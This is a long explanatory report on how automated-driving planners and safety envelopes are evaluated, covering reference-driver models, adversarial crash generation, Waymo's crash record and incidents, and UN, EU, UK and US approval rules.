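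Real drivers differ from all of these models. In open-road experiments, *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) found that drivers often accept a short gap for a while after another vehicle moves in ahead of them, which lets them avoid braking abruptly.

De Gelder and Op den Camp ran the four models on encounters from the German highD recordings. Nobody had crashed in the originals, so they repeated each encounter with ten starting gaps, from two seconds down to 0.2. The table gives the number of collisions:

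| Encounter | Runs | Time-to-collision rule | Competent driver | Fuzzy model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 3,620 | 349 | 538 | 387 | 266 |
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one | 8,190 | 195 | 65 | 23 | 21 |
| Car ahead brakes | 4,820 | 2,202 | 1,303 | 15 | 6 |

When the car ahead braked, the competent driver crashed in 27% of runs and RSS in 0.1%. The first two models do not react to the lead car's braking until the time to collision is short. A planner that crashed in 10% of these runs would look much safer than the competent driver but far more dangerous than RSS. The two researchers leave open which model is the right baseline.

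Simplifying the encounter can change the result too. The regulation assumes that a car cutting in holds a constant forward speed. Including the car's acceleration brought the results closer to those from the full recordings. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually produced false alarms, because it gave the reference driver less time to react.

A reference model can also give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulation to estimate how likely it is that a skilled, attentive driver could not avoid the collision. A probability suits borderline cases better because even good drivers vary in how fast they react.

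### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", which represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. No real driver meets this standard, because everyone looks away sometimes.

Most of the models above have a fixed reaction time. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues argue in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that this is unrealistic, because people react faster when danger develops quickly. It is also often unclear when the reaction time should start. NIEON's response time therefore increases with how long the surprising behaviour takes to unfold, following a straight line fitted to real crashes and near-crashes. It reacts sooner to a car that pulls quickly out of a side street than to one that gradually drifts across the lane marking.

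NIEON can also steer. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result. A human driver would have to choose one without knowing the outcomes, so NIEON is a demanding standard.

Waymo's car must do at least as well as NIEON in each group of similar conflicts, on both collisions and serious injuries. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists. Engineers can make the standard stricter by shortening NIEON's response time, as they do for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. They also vary the response time to check that the scenes can separate good driving from bad. Scenes where NIEON crashes at every response time, or at none, are of little use for this.

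The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, and the test doesn't estimate what happens to other road users after an evasive manoeuvre. A planner that brakes hard in any uncertain situation could therefore score well while causing crashes behind it. This is a serious omission when testing cars with a safety envelope, because they usually brake when the envelope is breached.

Waymo has also used reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the company's software in place of the human drivers in crashes from its service area in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it looks because software that stops at red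 lights will avoid crashes that the original driver caused by running one.

Scanlon and colleagues then compared Waymo's software with NIEON in the 16 cases where the car had to take urgent action to avoid or soften a crash. The software avoided 12 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two crashes in 16 is too small to establish which is better at avoiding collisions, but NIEON's results suggest that a sober, attentive human could have prevented many of these deaths.

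NIEON started each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's car had chosen. The comparison therefore covers only the emergency response and excludes any benefit from Waymo's car approaching more carefully than a human would have.

Newer models of how drivers avoid collisions may make fixed rules less necessary. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes one that reproduces, with the same parameter values, how people respond when the car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car strays into their lane.

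### The same crashes under three reference drivers

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues introduced CARS, which generates hostile encounters and then checks whether the crashes were avoidable. At every step, it picks the neighbouring car most likely to create a conflict as the attacker. It switches attackers in 12 to 16% of runs, when another car has become the greater threat. The attacker follows a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for getting closer to the car being tested and hitting it.

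The reward has no term for whether a crash can be avoided. It does include rewards for closing in steadily, which the team expected to produce conflicts that build up before the impact. This probably explains why a careful driver could avoid most of them.

For each crash, the software replays the attacker's path and puts a reference driver in the ego vehicle. This driver follows the ego vehicle's original path and can only slow down. If it avoids the collision, the crash counts as the planner's fault. The main reference driver is the fuzzy model. The others are RSS and a competent-driver model that the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association published in 2020.

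The table gives the percentage of crashes that each reference driver avoided:

| Recordings | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets in Boston and Singapore | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
| Chinese motorways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| A German roundabout | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 |

If the fuzzy model avoids a high percentage of the crashes, that is good for the test but bad for the planner, because few of the planner's crashes are excusable. On the city streets, the fuzzy model avoided only 7% of the crashes that STRIVE produced, 21% of those from the interception rule and 45% of those from SafeSim. The CARS figure changed little with two other planners (87.8% and 86.0%).

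Many of the CARS crashes were not difficult to avoid. The fuzzy model avoided 362 of the city crashes, and it needed only gentle braking in 36% of those and something close to an emergency stop in 7%. The planner therefore had clear weaknesses, which a test made up of extreme attacks could easily have hidden.

At the roundabout, cars approach from the side along curved paths, where braking is less useful. A driver who could steer might have avoided some of the other 42.5% of crashes, so the fuzzy model's figure is a minimum for the share of crashes that were avoidable. Xiao and colleagues prove this for any crash in which the attacker's path stays the same.

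Keeping the attacker's path the same also makes the reference driver's task easier. The attacker adjusted to the planner's movements throughout the original run, but in the replay it cannot adjust to the reference driver. The reference driver never regains speed it has lost, so slowing by just 1 m/s three seconds before the impact leaves the car 3 metres short of the collision point. That may be enough for the attacker to pass in front, but a real driver forcing a way in might have slowed down too. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often a careful driver would escape an attacker who kept responding.

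### Setting a pass mark

Of the 408 crashes on city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8%, one or two avoided 24% (about 98 crashes), and none avoided 2.2%. The planner would be at fault in about 325 crashes under the Japanese model, 362 under the fuzzy model and 396 under RSS. It would be at fault in 301 if fault required all three drivers to avoid the crash, and in 399 if it required only one.

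A pass mark based on avoidable crashes therefore means little without the reference model and its parameter values. It would be sensible to count a crash as a clear failure by the planner if all three models avoid it, and to have people examine the crashes on which the models disagree. The reference model also needs to suit the road. At a roundabout, a model that can only brake will class some crashes as unavoidable that a human might have avoided by steering.

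RSS avoided the most crashes of the three reference drivers, so it is the strictest standard for an ordinary planner, but it may be the most lenient for a planner that already uses RSS. In the earlier example, the leader brakes harder than the engineers assumed, and an ego vehicle that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it. A reference driver using RSS with the same values would also hit the leader, so the crash would count as unavoidable, even though slightly harder braking would have prevented it.

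Judging a planner with an RSS envelope against a reference driver also based on RSS would be circular, because the test would repeat the assumption that caused the crash. Xiao and colleagues' figures don't have this problem, because the planner they tested was not built on RSS. For a planner with an RSS envelope, the reference driver should come from a different model, with values that the planner's engineers did not choose. Results also need caution when a company sets the strictness of its own reference driver.

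Even with an independent reference driver, a test can classify a crash as unavoidable when the planner created the emergency. Suppose the ego vehicle follows 5 metres behind another car at 15 m/s, and the leader brakes at 7 m/s². If the replay starts at that moment, a reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30 metres to stop but has only 21. The crash counts as unavoidable, although a longer gap would have prevented it. Such a test therefore gives no advantage to a planner whose envelope would have kept that gap. A weighted crash rate does reflect the difference, because a planner that tailgates will crash more often when leaders brake.

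## What do driverless operators and regulators rely on outside the simulator?

Waymo combines a learned planner with a separate check, as the highest-scoring planners on nuPlan do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network that takes in camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. An onboard validation layer then verifies these trajectories. The network also outputs a list of objects and a map of the road, so the layer can measure distances to them.

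Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It is unclear how separate the layer is, because in the 2025 description the network that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If that network fails to detect a lorry, the check may miss it too, unless the layer has its own perception. Neither document gives a formula or threshold, describes the fallback manoeuvre, or reports how often the layer rejects a plan.

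Waymo presents the layer as an advantage over its rivals. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models hallucinate. The argument is reasonable, but he has a commercial interest in it, and outsiders can't test it without details of the layer.

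Mobileye does publish an explicit envelope, made up of the RSS formula and the braking response. It also reports that a Chinese industry body has approved a standard that uses RSS to define minimum distances and proper responses. But how a car behaves also depends on the values used in the formula. In the earlier example at 30 m/s, changing one braking value cut the safe distance from 70 metres to 31. Mobileye's description gives no values for its own cars.

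The table summarises what six companies say about their designs.

| Company | Learned part | Separate check | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Generates trajectories | Onboard validation layer | No |
| Mobileye | Works alongside hand-engineered parts | RSS | Yes, without the values its cars use |
| NVIDIA | End-to-end driving network | Conventional safety software running in parallel | Safety Force Field, but its role in current cars is unclear |
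| Aurora (lorries) | Proposes and ranks manoeuvres | Fixed rules called invariants | No |
| Zoox | Main driving system | Collision-avoidance system running in parallel | No |
| Tesla | One network from camera images to driving commands | None described in detail | No |

### Waymo's crash record

The largest public record of driverless crashes is also Waymo's. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's published safety data. The table compares their crashes per million miles with a human benchmark, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

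| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance. The count could also rise, because Waymo waits for the police report before classing a crash as serious and lists its severity as unknown until then.

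The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Many human drivers never report minor injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

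The choice of benchmark affects the results for each city. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so most of the difference between the two reductions comes from the human rates.

Waymo's staff produce this analysis, which is a clear conflict of interest. The crash reports it uses go to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo lists them so that others can repeat the calculation. Quartz notes that the research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

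The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The 88 include both crashes in which another vehicle ran into a Waymo car and any in which a Waymo car ran into another vehicle, so the count doesn't show whether hard braking by Waymo's cars was a cause.

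The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If it brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into someone else, that crash does not count. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars were not touched, so the omission is fair to both sides, but it could hide some of the harm caused by an overcautious envelope.

### Why the record can't isolate the envelope

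This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, but it doesn't show how much any one part of the system contributes. The cars also have lidar and radar, detailed maps and remote assistants, and they have no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also chooses where they operate. Any of these could account for part of the 82%.

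Waymo could measure what the validation layer contributes by running the same planner on the same streets with the layer switched off, but this would endanger people. Vitelli and colleagues made this kind of comparison in simulation. It would be safer for Waymo to record every trajectory the layer rejects and simulate what would have happened without it, though the result would depend on how realistically the simulated road users behaved.

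Because the benchmark leaves out freeways, the comparison also can't establish how safely the cars follow others at 30 m/s.

### Stopped school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. By early December, the school district in Austin had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars that month, but the district had already reported further cases after an update meant to fix the problem.

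An envelope based only on distance would not have prevented this. A car can pass a stationary bus slowly, with plenty of space to the side, and satisfy every RSS rule on following and sideways distance. The rule about hidden road users would make the car slow down in case a child stepped out from behind the bus, but not wait until the bus driver folded the stop sign away.

The missing rule is easy to write. The controller that Selvaraj and colleagues verified already handles a red light by requiring a speed of zero at a given position, and the same requirement could handle a bus's extended stop sign. Determining whether the sign is extended is harder. In the case mentioned earlier, a car passed a bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A correct traffic rule would also have failed if it had relied on that information.

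Putting remote advice through the onboard checks helps only if the car has reliable information of its own, which a car requesting help probably lacks. The safest default would be to treat any stopped school bus as loading until the car's own sensors clearly show otherwise, even if a remote assistant disagrees. The car would sometimes wait behind an empty bus as a result.

Waymo's 2026 description says that the validation layer checks traffic laws, but it does not list the laws or mention school buses. Readers therefore cannot tell whether, when the cars passed the buses, the layer had no suitable rule, had the wrong information or was not yet checking traffic laws.

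### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

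If these figures are right, the car's quick reaction mattered a great deal, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the figures come from Waymo's own measurements and model. As in the reconstructed crashes described earlier, the modelled driver also starts at the speed the car had chosen.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Driving about 1 mph slower might have been enough to avoid the collision. When a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount, which here is 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started braking at the same place at 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would therefore have stopped just as it reached the child. The speeds are approximate, so the margin could be larger or smaller.

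Under RSS, the rule for hidden road users would apply outside a school. Children may run into the road there, so an assumed top pedestrian speed based on walking adults would be too low.

### Injuries from sudden braking

Cautious braking can hurt people too. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. The figures come from US workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. One Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path.

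Zoox test drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the software had detected something that wasn't there. An envelope makes such errors worse if it brakes fully for every detected object. Increasing the braking gradually, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose for cars with human drivers, would reduce the harm from false alarms but require longer gaps.

An injury rate can't be calculated from the 24 cases because the report doesn't give the test drivers' mileage. The cases also don't separate necessary emergency stops from false alarms, or an envelope's interventions from the planner's own decisions. One Zoox employee described abrupt stops when the whole system shut down, which is a different fault. The injuries are still a good reason to count hard braking against a system in tests, as Vitelli and colleagues did, instead of counting only collisions.

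### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. Because countries belong to different treaties, the rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's records, the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom were among those that voted for one version, a global technical regulation, on 24 June. The other version, a UN Regulation, lets a vehicle approved in one participating country be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News reports that an official told AFP he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

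New global rules for driverless vehicles require the car to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also record safety data on board and report on the car's performance after launch.

Under the draft UN regulation, manufacturers must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology, so a manufacturer may use RSS, another envelope or none. A forum record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) confirms that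 the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". RSS has a similar aim, and both need a definition of what counts as causing a collision. RSS defines this with a formula, though people dispute the answer it gives. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer has to propose an interpretation, perhaps based on IEEE 2846, and persuade the authority to accept it.

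The flexible approach has an advantage for learned planners, because a fixed list of tests would give companies a reason to train for those tests. But it gives the authority's staff the hard job of judging a long technical argument written by the company that wants approval. The forum was preparing guidance on suitable evidence, with a draft due for discussion in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

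### The EU's numerical limits

The EU already has more specific rules for approving driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. The RSS following distance is designed for the same situation, but the regulation leaves the manufacturer to work out how large the gap should be.

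For cut-ins, the regulation does give a formula. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, is at least

*r*/2*β* + *ρ* + ½*τ*,

where *r* is the closing speed, *β* is the car's hardest braking (6 m/s²), *ρ* is its reaction time (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

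Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 25 m/s cuts in. The EU limit is 5/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 0.67 seconds, which is a gap of 3.3 metres at the closing speed of 5 m/s. RSS with the original example values requires 87 metres, but this is the gap the ego vehicle should restore after the cut-in, while the EU limit is the point below which a crash may be excusable. The EU formula assumes that the other car holds its speed. A cut-in followed immediately by hard braking seems to fall outside both EU requirements, although it is one of the hardest situations for an envelope.

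For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the formula assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², because hard braking could throw the passengers over. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, such a vehicle has to avoid the collision only if the time to collision is at least 3.05 seconds, compared with 1.41 for other vehicles. The regulation therefore permits more collisions with vehicles that cut in, to reduce injuries on board.

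Under the EU rule's separate limits for pedestrians, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting anyone in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. By Waymo's figures, the car in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h, or slightly more, since it was travelling at under 6 mph when it hit the child. It might therefore have narrowly failed, but the EU rule does not apply in California, and the result would depend on how the authority set up the test.

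The manufacturer must also set a target for the remaining risk, and the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, that is one death in 200 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this target would take about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice Waymo's total. Approval before launch therefore has to be based mainly on simulation, tests and argument.

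Europe also limits how many driverless vehicles can be on the road while this evidence accumulates. A manufacturer may register up to 1,500 of each type a year under a small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) lifts the cap first for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anything in their path. At that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in less than 6 metres, so the collision rule is much easier to meet than it would be on a motorway.

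### Britain, the United States and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company has to take legal responsibility for how the car drives, and journeys with nobody in charge on board need a licensed operator. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services before then.

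The United States has no federal approval test for removing a safety driver. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which do not cover how automated software drives. Sidley notes that the American vote for the UN rules does not change this, because each country decides whether to put them into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would give NHTSA clearer authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

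For now, NHTSA acts mainly after something has gone wrong, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. Each company decides when its software is ready. Waymo (2025) has published the criteria it uses, which lets outsiders criticise them, but no federal authority has to approve its decision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars for public use. For driverless testing, the company must have a communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police and emergency services. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

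Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, officers had no driver to ticket. These notices could reveal failures that hurt nobody and don't appear in crash records, such as the school-bus cases.

### How must a company show that its simulator is credible?

A manufacturer can use simulated miles to support a safety case only if it shows that the simulator is accurate enough. Shortly before the June vote, an amendment to the UN rules required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

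The EU regulation has a separate set of principles for simulation, which require the manufacturer to explain what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces real data, whether its code and inputs are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the purpose. Suitability is especially important because a simulator can be accurate for one use and misleading for another. For example, IDM traffic may be good enough for testing how smoothly a car brakes behind others, but not how it merges into a queue.

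The most direct check on a simulator is to run the same test on a track and compare speeds, distances and braking. A few track runs can confirm the car's own movements, such as how quickly it stops, but not how often rare crashes will happen. Even if the simulator correctly predicts a crash in 3% of runs, there is a 74% chance that ten track runs will all be crash-free, so ten clean runs can't reliably distinguish a 3% crash rate from zero.

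Another option is to compare overall crash rates, as in the Autoware tests, but matching rates among human drivers does not show how those drivers would respond to an automated car.

Waymo's planner, its simulator and the software that grades the driving all come from the same underlying model. This is efficient, but an error in the model could affect all three. If the model underestimates how often children run out from behind parked cars, the planner may drive too fast past parked cars, the simulator may rarely test this situation, and the grading software may not penalize the speed. Real driving can expose such errors. Waymo says that driving without a human driver reveals situations that simulation may smooth over.

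There is some direct evidence that a policy trained in simulation can drive a real vehicle. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in CARLA and used it to drive a full-size electric van in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy followed another vehicle, avoided an obstacle and responded to a stop sign without any training on real roads.

The policy could not drive the van directly. In CARLA, it received a perfect overhead map of its surroundings, but the van had only a single front camera. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the camera images into a similar map, using software that labels the parts of an image and a geometric projection onto the road. They also translated the policy's outputs into physical commands for the van, which took about 30 minutes of calibration. Without these steps, the system performed much worse.

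They also derived a limit on how much performance the policy can lose in the transfer, based on three sources of error that engineers can reduce separately, which makes it easier to find out why a transfer has failed. But three simple situations are a proof of concept and can't confirm that a crash rate measured in CARLA would hold on the road.

The same differences affect a safety envelope. Real brakes and steering take time to respond, and the delay varies between vehicles. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, an RSS envelope with the original example values will leave the car about 9 metres too close at 30 m/s, even though the envelope passed every simulated test.
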